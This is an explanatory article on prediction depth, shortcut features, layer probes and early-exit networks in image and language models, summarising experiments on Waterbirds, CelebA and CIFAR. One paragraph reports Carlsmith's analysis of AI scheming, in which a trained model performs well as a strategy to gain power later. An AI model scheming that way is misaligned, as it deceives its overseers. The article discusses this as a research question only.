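# Prediction depth and shortcut features: are shortcuts decided in a network's early layers?

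## Layers, shortcuts and the question of speed

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of a bird, by passing it through a series of processing steps called layers. For many inputs, the network has in effect reached its answer before the last layer, and *prediction depth* measures where that happens. A *shortcut feature* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Several research groups have connected the two ideas, arguing that networks pick up shortcuts in their early layers. If they are right, the early layers may be a good place to look for shortcuts before they do harm. Some people would go further and conclude that training favours answers a network can compute quickly,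 but that much broader claim needs different evidence.

### From input to answer

Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations for that input. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last outputs a score for every possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Computing the scores from the pixels is called a forward pass. Training runs many forward passes on labelled examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the network's internal settings (its weights) to reduce the error.

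Many of the image networks in this literature are residual networks, or ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In a plain network each layer replaces what came before it. In a residual network a small block of layers computes a change, F(x), and the network adds that change to the block's input:

y = F(x) + x

The "+ x" is the residual connection, which makes deeper networks easier to train. Without it, a network of 34 layers misclassified slightly more validation images than one of 18 layers (28.5% against 27.9%), even though the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and have its remaining layers pass their input on unchanged. This is hard for plain layers to learn. A residual block can do it easily because F only has to shrink to zero, and the 34-layer residual network reduced the error to 25.0%. The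 connection also lets a pattern extracted in an early block reach the end of the network almost unchanged, though the final layer may not use it. He and colleagues call these links "shortcut connections", but they are unrelated to shortcut features.

A standard network runs every layer on every input. The 50-layer ResNet performs about 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, whether the image is a clear photo of a gull or a blur. Unless an engineer has added a way to stop early, an answer that settles in the activations at layer 10 takes as much time and electricity to compute as one that settles at layer 49.

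### Birds and backgrounds

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training photographs 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds appear over land. The bird is the core feature because it defines the task and predicts the label against any background. The background is a shortcut feature, and a network that used it alone would classify 95% of the training images correctly.

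Many authors write "spurious feature" instead of "shortcut feature". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two terms as largely synonymous, though "spurious" tends to suggest an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" something a model learns easily. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to separate stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right rule, so position is a shortcut only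 in relation to what people wanted the network to learn.

Shortcuts are not simple by definition, so their early appearance in a network is informative. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) imagine a task of sorting even numbers from odd ones, in which every even training image also has a composite number in the corner and every odd one has a prime. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but the model does not use it because telling primes from composites is harder than telling even from odd. If a white patch replaced the prime, the model would use it, because the patch is easier to detect than whether a number is odd.

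On most training images the shortcut and the core feature point to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Bias-conflicting examples, such as a landbird over water, are informative because the shortcut points to the wrong label. Researchers therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. It can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a 50-layer ResNet on the bird task in the ordinary way and got 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The same network had classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

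### The datasets that recur

That bird task is a real benchmark called Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forest. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Networks for this task usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, so they have already learned many visual features before they are trained on Waterbirds. Any finding about which layer represents the bird and which represents the background therefore partly reflects the ImageNet training.

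The same researchers set up a second task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. CelebA should be a harder test than Waterbirds for the idea that shortcuts always appear in earlier layers, because a network can presumably extract hair colour at least as easily as the mix of facial cues that indicate gender. Both benchmarks remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on them and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

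The third family of datasets is artificial, which gives experimenters far more control. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked an easy picture on a hard one. Each image in one class joins a handwritten zero from the MNIST digit collection to a small colour photograph of an automobile from CIFAR-10. Each image in the other class joins a one to a truck. Either half is enough to give the label. To find out which half a trained network relied on, they shuffled one half at random across the test images. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits and did not change when they shuffled the vehicles. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, and training several networks together as an ensemble did not fix this. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) use the same pairing, under the name CIFAR-MNIST, in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in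 Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*.

Dominoes is a related but more flexible dataset. In the version that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, the top half of each image shows a zero or a one and serves as the shortcut. The bottom half shows the core feature, which has three levels of difficulty: a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. Experimenters can set the shortcut to agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Murali and colleagues keep this layout but also use shortcuts that are harder than the core feature. Blanking out the top half at test time gives "core-only" accuracy, which directly measures how well the network classifies images without the shortcut.

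### Reading a layer, and what a reading proves

Researchers use probes to find out what a layer's activations contain. A probe is a simple classifier fitted to the activations of one layer while the network itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For a layer's activations h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability for each label, and only W and b are fitted. On a 50-layer ResNet with ImageNet's labels, the probe's error was 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at nearly every block in between.

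Later layers put information about the picture into a more usable form, but they can't add to it, because each layer can only rework what the previous one passed on. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains the lion, but a person looking at it wouldn't recognize the animal. So saying that a feature "appears" at layer 8 means that a classifier of a particular simplicity can first pick it out there. A more powerful probe might have found it in an earlier layer.

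A feature's decodability is the accuracy with which a probe recovers it. High decodability doesn't show that the network uses the feature in producing its answer. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the network are trained separately, for different purposes, and that the probe's success shows only a correlation between the activations and the feature.

Probes can decode features that a network doesn't use for any task, and the clearest demonstration comes from untrained networks. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed AlexNet, an older image network, with its weights still at their random starting values. They could decode colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer. On images of large letters drawn in small copies of other letters, probes identified both the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the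 time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Trained networks show the same gap. On Dominoes images where the shortcut always matched the label in training, Kirichenko and colleagues found 0% worst-group accuracy, because the network's predictions followed the digit whenever the halves disagreed. Yet a simple classifier fitted to the last convolutional layer of the same network recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was a digit or a garment, though telling cars from trucks was harder. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for the original digit-and-vehicle images, where networks learned features of the vehicles even though their predictions followed the digits. Being able to decode the core feature doesn't guarantee an easy repair. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data helps the worst group,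 but Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the refitted network remains susceptible to the shortcut.

Removing a feature and measuring the change in output gives stronger evidence that a network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Before deletion, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for that guess. Deleting this property left word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while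 deleting an equal number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Both properties were decodable at that layer, but BERT needed only parts of speech there to predict words. The experiment was on the final layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a probe may be able to read a feature at a different layer from the one where the network uses it.

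### Three claims that get run together

The statement that "shortcuts are decided in the early layers" can mean at least three things.

1. A probe can read shortcut features from earlier layers than core features.
2. Examples that the network answers by a shortcut settle at earlier layers than examples it answers by the core feature.
3. Training prefers shortcuts because they take fewer computational steps.

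The literature often moves between these three claims without saying so. Tiwari and Shenoy assume that simple features are quick to learn and available in the layers nearest the input, but they warn that simple, spurious, early-layer and early-learned features are not always the same, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Murali and colleagues combine separate premises: shortcuts do harm only when they are easier to learn than the core feature, early layers tend to learn easy features, and training picks up easy features first. They conclude that watching the early layers early in training can expose harmful shortcuts, which doesn't require a preference for speed. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others, so each experiment has to be judged against all three.

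The claim about reading is the easiest to test, using probes for both features at every layer, but the test has all the weaknesses of probes. The claim about settling is about when the network's answer becomes fixed. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found that networks effectively decide easy examples after a few layers and hard ones much later. It measures this by prediction depth, the earliest layer from which every later nearest-neighbour probe agrees with the network's final answer. Shortcut examples plausibly count as easy, but early readability alone doesn't establish that. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's final scores are close to the sum of one score for the background and one for the bird. Such a network might make the background readable very early and still have no settled answer until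 it adds the bird's score.

The claim about training is causal and is the hardest to support. Ordinary training doesn't penalize the use of later layers, all of which run anyway, so a bias towards fewer steps would have to come from something other than the amount of computation. The same pattern also has other possible explanations. The network may have learned the shortcut first, or the shortcut may be more available, meaning easier to extract from the input, perhaps because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely on a more available feature over one that predicts the label better. In their synthetic data, the bias towards the shortcut grew as they added layers. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the speed explanation, in which extra layers should make it easier for the network to use the slower, better feature.

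The causal claim also matters for debates about AI scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether training might produce a model that performs well partly as a strategy for gaining power later, and puts the chance at roughly 25% for a somewhat better-than-human, goal-directed model trained by standard methods. Some arguments about the likelihood of scheming depend on a speed bias in training, so it matters whether the work on shortcuts gives any evidence of one.

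## Prediction depth: how it is computed and what it tracks

Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth in 2021 to measure how hard an image is for a particular network. It measures what happens to the image between the first and last layers of a trained network. Earlier measures used only networks' outputs. One counted how often networks misclassified an image they had not trained on, and another recorded how many training steps passed before the network's answer for an image stopped changing. Researchers have since applied prediction depth to medical scans, tables of data and language models, sometimes with a different kind of probe and once under another name.

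### The procedure

The original probes are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which need no fitting. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Run every training image through the finished network and store its activations at each chosen layer, together with its label.
2. Run the image of interest through the network. At each chosen layer, find the 30 training images whose stored activations are closest to its own, and take the most common label among them as that layer's reading.
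3. Do the same for the raw pixels, which count as layer 0, and for the softmax output at the end of the network.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every reading, through to the last, matches the network's own answer.

If f_j(x) is the reading at layer j for image x, and f(x) is the network's final answer, the prediction depth is

D(x) = min { ℓ : f_j(x) = f(x) for every j ≥ ℓ }

Suppose six probes, numbered from 0, predict dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat for a picture, and the network answers cat. The depth is 3 because probes 3 to 5 all match the network's answer. Probe 1 also predicted cat, but it doesn't count because probe 2 went back to dog. If all six had predicted cat, the depth would be 0, meaning that a comparison of raw pixels already gave the network's answer. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the depth would still be 3 if the picture showed a dog.

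An image gets no depth if the softmax probe's prediction differs from the network's. This happened to fewer than one image in 10,000 in every model that Baldock and colleagues trained, and to none in most of them. It would be much more common in a half-trained network, whose last layers are still changing. Murali and colleagues wanted to follow depth during training, so they added a rule for such cases. In a two-class task, they treat a neighbour vote within 0.1 of an even split as invalid, and an image's depth is "undefined" if the vote is invalid at any of the last three layers. Their formula also compares each probe with the later probes instead of with the network's prediction, which makes almost no difference once training has finished.

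The number of neighbours matters little. Baldock and colleagues got similar probe accuracies with 3, 10 and 30, and Murali and colleagues, who used 29, saw no change in their results between 5 and 30. Probe placement affects prediction depth more directly. In their 2021 experiments on VGG16, a plain convolutional network, Baldock and colleagues put a probe after each convolution and one after the softmax, so depths run from 0 to 14. In ResNet18 they put one after each residual block, which contains two convolutions, so one step of depth covers about twice as many layers as in VGG16.

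### The 2021 experiments

Baldock and colleagues used four image datasets: Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network with no convolutions, on each dataset. For every pairing of dataset and architecture, they trained 250 networks, each with a different random tenth of the training images held out for validation, and 25 more on the full training set. Each image was held out from about 25 of the 250 networks and used to train the rest, so it has two average depths, one for when it was held out and one for when it was used in training.

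The networks were small and not very accurate by current standards, partly because they were trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). ResNet18 reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, while the MLP reached only 59% and 29%.

Prediction depth behaved as expected for a measure of difficulty. Average depth rose from Fashion MNIST to SVHN to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which is how most people would rank the tasks by difficulty. Images whose predictions settled at the input looked typical of their class, while those whose predictions settled only at the softmax were confusing or mislabeled. Individual images also had similar depths in networks trained from different random starting weights. Depths agreed well across architectures too, though VGG16 matched ResNet18 better than it matched the MLP, presumably because VGG16 and ResNet18 both use convolutions.

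Prediction depth also tracks how stable an answer is when the network is retrained. For each image, Baldock and colleagues took the networks that had not trained on it and found their most common answer, the consensus class. The share of networks giving that answer is the image's consensus-consistency. When they plotted this share against average depth, the images lay above a straight line that slopes downwards as depth increases. Retrained networks almost always give the same answer for an image with a low depth, but their answers may vary for one with a high depth. High depth doesn't guarantee disagreement, because the line is only a lower bound. The pattern held for every dataset and architecture, with a different slope for each. The depth of a test image in one network also predicted how far 24 other networks would agree about it, so a single network gives a rough estimate of uncertainty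 that normally requires an ensemble.

However, networks can agree on the wrong class. Images with low prediction depth were nearly always classified correctly when the consensus class was correct, but almost never when it was wrong, because the networks consistently predicted the same wrong class. Accuracy was higher on average for images with low prediction depth only because the consensus is usually correct.

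Depth also tracks how far an image is from getting a different answer. The output margin is the gap between the network's highest score and its second highest. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the answer, which Baldock and colleagues estimated from the scores z and their gradients:

γ ≈ min over j ≠ i of |z_i − z_j| / ‖∇ₓ(z_i − z_j)‖

Here i is the predicted class and j is any other class. The numerator is the gap in scores, and the denominator is how quickly that gap changes as the pixels change. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 networks, depth correlated at −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin, with both margins on a logarithmic scale. Baldock and colleagues take a wide margin as a sign that the network's learned function is simple near that image. Images with low depth also tended to be learned earlier in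 training, though the layer at which an answer settles and the training step at which it was learned are separate quantities.

To test whether the link with margins would survive an intervention, they trained VGG16 in a way that does not push it to build up a margin. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the correct label's lead grows, so training continues to widen that lead after the answer is right. A zero-margin hinge loss sums the amounts by which wrong labels outscore the correct one, so it drops to zero as soon as the correct label is ahead. They combined this loss with very small steps, each computed on the whole training set, which removes the random noise of ordinary training. The task was to separate horses from deer in 4,096 images. The average output margin fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and the training images formed clean clusters by class only in the last layers.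 Changing only the loss or only the optimiser did not produce this result.

The same VGG16 settled on its answers early under one training recipe and late under another, so the architecture alone does not determine where answers settle. The result is weaker evidence that margins are the cause, because the altered network was also much less accurate (69.5% against 87.6%) and its probes did only slightly better than those in an untrained network. A network that has learned little may cluster its images late for reasons unrelated to margins. Baldock and colleagues also say that many unknown factors could contribute.

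### Four kinds of difficulty

An image can have a very different depth in networks that trained on it than in networks that did not. Its depth when held out shows how readily a network classifies an image it has not seen, while its depth as a training image shows how easily the network connects it with others that have the same label. Each depth can be low or high, which gives four extremes, illustrated here with the bird pictures that came closest to each in ResNet18.

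| Kind of example | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | CIFAR-10 birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds flying against blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare types of bird |

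The second row is the most important for work on shortcuts. When such an image is new to the network, its neighbours belong to the wrong class from the early layers through to the output. The network's confidence in the wrong class rises steadily from layer to layer, just as confidence in the right class does for an easy image. Held-out depth can't distinguish the two cases because it is measured against the network's own answer. If a network classified a landbird over water by the background, the image would probably fall into this group, with a low depth and a wrong answer. Testing whether early answers are shortcut answers therefore requires looking at correctness as well as depth.

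Mislabelled images behave the same way, and they help to explain the high depth in training. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the images random labels. Probes in early layers tended to place a mislabelled image in its original class, and only probes in later layers matched the false label the network had memorised.

In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) built a visual tool to examine this kind of mismatch. They compared prediction depth with two other measures of difficulty, which were how mixed the labels are among an image's nearest neighbours in raw pixels and how often 51 human annotators disagreed with the given label. Their VGG16 classified 89.93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One of its errors was a truck photographed without its cabin, which it classified as a ship at a very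 low depth. When people find an image easy but the network gets it wrong at a low depth, their guide to such patterns lists reliance on spurious features as one possible explanation. Another is an unusual viewpoint, such as an aeroplane seen directly from the side with its wings hidden. They present these explanations as starting points that need further tests, and depth alone could not distinguish between them.

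For the third kind, "ambiguous unless the label is given", the early layers are often right and the later ones wrong. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to that extreme and classified each using ResNet18 networks that had not trained on it. The nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network.

This remarkable gap comes largely from how the images were chosen. Finding them requires each image's depth in networks that trained on it, and training on an image requires its label. If the training depth is low, the image's neighbours from an early layer onwards have the label that the network predicts, which for a well-fitted training image is the true label. Choosing images for low training depth is therefore close to choosing images whose early neighbours have the right label, and the layer-4 probe then predicts that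 label. Also requiring a high held-out depth favours images that the full network gets wrong. For a new, unlabelled photograph, only the held-out depth is available. A high value fits the fourth kind of image equally well, and the early probes do badly on those images.

So the experiment shows that a correct answer can be present at layer 4 and lost later in the network, but it gives no rule for deciding when to trust layer 4. Meng and colleagues found a similar group when they inspected test images whose neighbours disagreed with the network's answer at every layer. They found many cats whose neighbours in the inner layers were consistently cats. Again, they needed the true label to know that the inner layers were right.

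### What the number depends on

A different probe can give a very different depth. When Baldock and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a linear probe, to VGG16's activations on CIFAR-10, it separated the whole training set perfectly after the first convolution. A depth defined with that probe would be 0 or 1 for practically every training image, removing the variation described above from the training split. Nearest-neighbour probes distinguish training images better because they are stricter. They require an image's activations to lie among those of its own class, not just on the correct side of a boundary.

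Baldock and colleagues also considered using the true label as the reference, but this would have required a separate rule for images that the network gets wrong. Another option was to train networks of different depths and record how many layers each held-out image needs. This is closer to what people usually mean by "needing" more layers, but it takes a lot of computation, and the ranking of images by difficulty can change with the depth of the network. Prediction depth is measured in one fixed network, so it does not directly show whether a shallower one could have learned the same answer.

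Early agreement can also arise without training. Hermann and Lampinen showed that probes can decode colours and shapes from untrained networks. Random layers can even make a task easier. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes on an untrained convolutional network reduced the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In the 2021 experiments, most Fashion MNIST images settled at layer 0, before the network had processed them, so a low depth there mainly reflects the pixels. Any claim about what training has put into the early layers needs a baseline from the same probes on the untrained network, which Baldock and colleagues ran for the hinge-loss experiment.

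Prediction depth also depends on the number and balance of the classes. In a two-class task, a probe that guesses at random matches the network's answer half the time, so an answer can appear to settle a layer or two early by chance. This rarely happens with 100 classes, which may explain part of the difference in average depth between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rarity can have the opposite effect. Baldock and colleagues note that networks process images from rare subgroups much like truly ambiguous ones. In Waterbirds, the prediction for a waterbird over land could settle late because few training images resemble it, regardless of how the network uses the background.

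Comparing prediction depth between architectures requires particular care. Baldock and colleagues rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1 for some of their plots. This puts networks of different lengths on a common axis, but it does not make one convolution equivalent to one residual block. The order of images by difficulty can also change with the architecture. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared a range of difficulty scores over many training runs on CIFAR-10 in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. Changing the architecture produced statistically significant changes in difficulty for many images. For most scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a VGG16 from a ResNet-20 every time.

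Kwok and colleagues did not measure prediction depth, but their finding that difficulty scores are noisy is relevant to it. When they averaged scores over five runs and compared the ranking with one from another five runs, the median image's rank changed by 3 to 10% of the dataset's size, depending on the score. Averages over whole datasets are probably steadier, since Murali and colleagues found that the order of their datasets by mean depth stayed the same over four random seeds. Arguments based on the depth of particular images in a single network are less reliable.

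The second finding is that the difficulty scores largely measure the same thing. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among them on training images. Kwok and colleagues say that this weakens the claim that prediction depth is an especially good predictor of other scores, since nearly any difficulty score predicts the others fairly well. If shortcut images have low prediction depth, it may be partly because they are easy by every measure, and a score that ignores layers might have identified them just as well.

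### From a description to a target, and beyond images

Some researchers soon tried to lower prediction depth, reasoning that shallow answers are more often consistent and correct. *Simulated Annealing in Early Layers Leads to Better Generalization* (2023) describes SEAL, a training method that repeatedly disturbs the early layers and lets them recover. SEAL moved more examples' answers into the early layers than ordinary training did, and the resulting networks generalised better. An earlier method in the same comparison, which makes the later layers forget, also lowered depth slightly but damaged the later layers' performance. Lower depth therefore doesn't guarantee a better network, as Baldock and colleagues had warned. They gave the example of freezing the later layers, which they did not expect to produce a network that generalises well.

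Other papers use prediction depth to compare versions of a task. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) studies data with numeric labels, some of them wrong. Its method divides the data into fragments and trains on contrasting pairs of them. The paper plots prediction depth to compare this with learning all the fragments at once, where the most common depth was nine, the last hidden level that the probes covered. The comparison assumes that average depth measures the difficulty of a whole dataset, as the 2021 experiments suggested.

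Baldock and colleagues expected their results to carry over to larger models and to tasks other than image classification, but did not test this. Later evidence is mixed. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) measured depth in five language models answering multiple-choice questions. Instead of nearest-neighbour probes, they used the tuned lens, which trains a small function for each layer to turn its activations into a prediction of the next word. If the link between depth and reliability held, wrong answers should settle later than right ones. They tended to, but only slightly. Of the 85 correlations they list between depth and wrong answers, one for each model on each set of questions, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and none reaches 0.5. (The paper's text gives the share below 0.3 as 80%, which is higher than in its table.) Right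 and wrong answers mostly settled at the same layers, with a sudden jump in probability.

It is unclear whether the weaker link reflects a real difference between language models and image networks or comes from the method. The probe is different, the only possible answers are the option letters, and a wrong answer is only a rough stand-in for an uncertain one. The bird pictures show that a network can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also note that there has been little research on prediction depth in language models.

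The result on tabular data was closer to the original. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied TabPFN-3, a network that classifies a table row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. They use the same rule as prediction depth, which they call "stabilization depth", but read each of the 24 layers with the model's own decoder. This decoder retrieves the labels of similar rows, somewhat like a nearest-neighbour probe. Across 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions reached their final class by layer 9 (counting from 0) and stayed there. Predictions settled later on harder datasets and changed more often for rows whose closest neighbours belonged to another class. Both findings fit the 2021 account of depth as difficulty.

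Gong and colleagues also found that later layers kept changing the activations of rows whose answers had settled early, with some of the largest changes close to the output. To check whether the final decoder was simply a poor fit for early layers, they trained a separate readout for each layer on 72 of the datasets. Accuracy still rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. In the wider analysis, most of the benefit of extra layers went to the ambiguous rows.

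Prediction depth cannot be used to decide when to stop a network early, because computing it requires the final answer and the prediction read from every earlier layer. By the time anyone knows that the prediction for an input settled at layer 9, the network has already run all 24 layers.

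## Early exits and overthinking

A network that stops early has to decide using only what it has computed so far. Engineers build such networks to save time and electricity, and they have found that the networks can classify many images correctly halfway through or sooner. Networks even classify some images correctly partway through but incorrectly at the end.

### How a network stops early

A multi-exit network is an ordinary network, called the backbone, with small internal classifiers attached to some of its layers. Each internal classifier turns the activations at its layer into a probability for every label. Most have only one or two layers. The early layers of an image network produce very many activations, so designers usually shrink these before classifying them by pooling, which replaces each patch of neighbouring values with its average or maximum.

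There are two main ways to train the internal classifiers. An engineer can train the backbone first, freeze it, and then fit the classifiers, which makes them much like probes. The alternative is joint training, which adjusts the backbone and all the classifiers together to minimise a weighted sum of their errors:

L_total = L_final + Σ α_k L_k

Here L_k is the loss at exit k and α_k is its weight. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) also describes a layer-by-layer method, which trains one layer with its own classifier, freezes it and moves on to the next. Under joint training, errors at an early exit change the backbone's weights, so the early layers learn features that serve both that exit's prediction and the later layers.

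When the finished network receives an image, it runs to the first exit and checks how confident the classifier is. The simplest rule stops if the highest probability exceeds a threshold. Another rule uses entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the C labels:

H = −(1 / log C) Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when every label has an equal share. With two labels at 95% and 5%, it is about 0.29. The network stops at this exit if the entropy is below the threshold and otherwise continues to the next one.

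Suppose a network has exits at 25% and 50% of its full cost. Half of the images leave at the first exit, 30% leave at the second and 20% go to the end. These shares are invented, but the calculation is the same for a real network:

0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 47.5%

The internal classifiers also add computation. If each uses 1% of the computation of a full run, the average rises to 49%, because every image runs the first classifier and half also run the second. A looser threshold might let half of the images that now reach the end leave at the second exit. The average would then fall by another five percentage points, but the network would make any extra errors that the second exit makes on those images.

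### BranchyNet and multi-scale dense networks

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) combined joint training with the entropy rule. On handwritten digits, 94% of images left a small network at its one early exit, and the network ran 5.4 times faster on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy. In a 110-layer ResNet classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, 42% left at the first exit, 14% at the second and 45% went to the end. The network ran almost twice as fast, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. The first exit branched off after only two convolutional layers but added four layers of its own, so its answers did not come from those two layers alone.

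Early exits can also damage the rest of the network. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a single internal classifier to a ResNet and trained everything jointly on CIFAR-100. The final classifier's accuracy dropped by up to 7%, with larger drops when the internal classifier was nearer the input. They suggest that the early layers had learned features for the internal classifier and discarded information that later layers needed.

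They also found that early classifiers did badly because early layers mostly carry fine detail, while recognising a whole object requires a coarser view. Their design keeps fine and coarse versions of the image at every stage and connects each layer to all later ones, so information that one layer discards can still reach the end of the network. The design matched a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the computation. On ImageNet, the images that left at the first exit with a correct label were typical pictures of their class, such as a plainly visible volcano, while those that needed the last exit were less typical.

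### Wasteful and destructive overthinking

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) used internal classifiers to study how an ordinary network's prediction changes across its layers. They studied four image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They attached six internal classifiers to each network, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. In one version they froze the backbone, which left the network's final predictions unchanged. In the other they trained the backbone and all the classifiers jointly.

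By their definition, a network overthinks an image if any internal classifier gives the correct label. Overthinking is wasteful because the remaining layers were unnecessary, and it is destructive if the final answer is wrong. This standard is looser than prediction depth because one correct internal answer is enough, even if the next classifier contradicts it. It also compares answers with the true label instead of the network's own final answer. If the first classifier labels an image correctly but the final answer is wrong, the network overthinks the image from the first classifier onwards, yet the image's prediction depth would be high because the final, wrong answer settles late.

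Their main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet with the backbone frozen. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of test images. The next five added 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4% that no earlier classifier had got right. No internal classifier was right on the remaining 29% of test images, which split into 4% that the full network got right and 25% that it got wrong. If each image could exit at the first classifier that got it right, the average computation would fall by 43%. On the easier CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the full network, and exiting this way would cut computation by 73%.

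In practice, a network cannot stop at its first correct answer, because the correct answer is unknown. Kaya and colleagues therefore used a confidence threshold to decide when to stop, and adjusted it to meet a fixed limit on computation. They report that early exits reduced average computation by more than 50% on both CIFAR datasets, and by more than 25% on Tiny ImageNet, while preserving accuracy. In their CIFAR-100 results at half the original computation, whether accuracy was preserved depended on the network and on how they trained it.

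| Network | Original accuracy | Half cost, frozen backbone | Half cost, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 68.8% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 75.1% | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| MobileNet | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% |

With joint training, VGG-16 and MobileNet beat their original accuracy with half the computation on both CIFAR datasets, while the two residual networks fell 0.4 to 3.1 points short of theirs. Unlike in Huang and colleagues' work, joint training did not generally harm the final answer, possibly because Kaya and colleagues gave the internal classifiers almost no weight at first and increased it gradually.

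Destructive overthinking is the more surprising result. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet test images. On 16% of the test set, its final output was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. Counting an image as correct if any classifier got it right would raise accuracy from 59% to 75%. Destructive overthinking therefore accounted for about 39% of VGG-16's errors. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 50%, but that is the maximum across all the networks and datasets.

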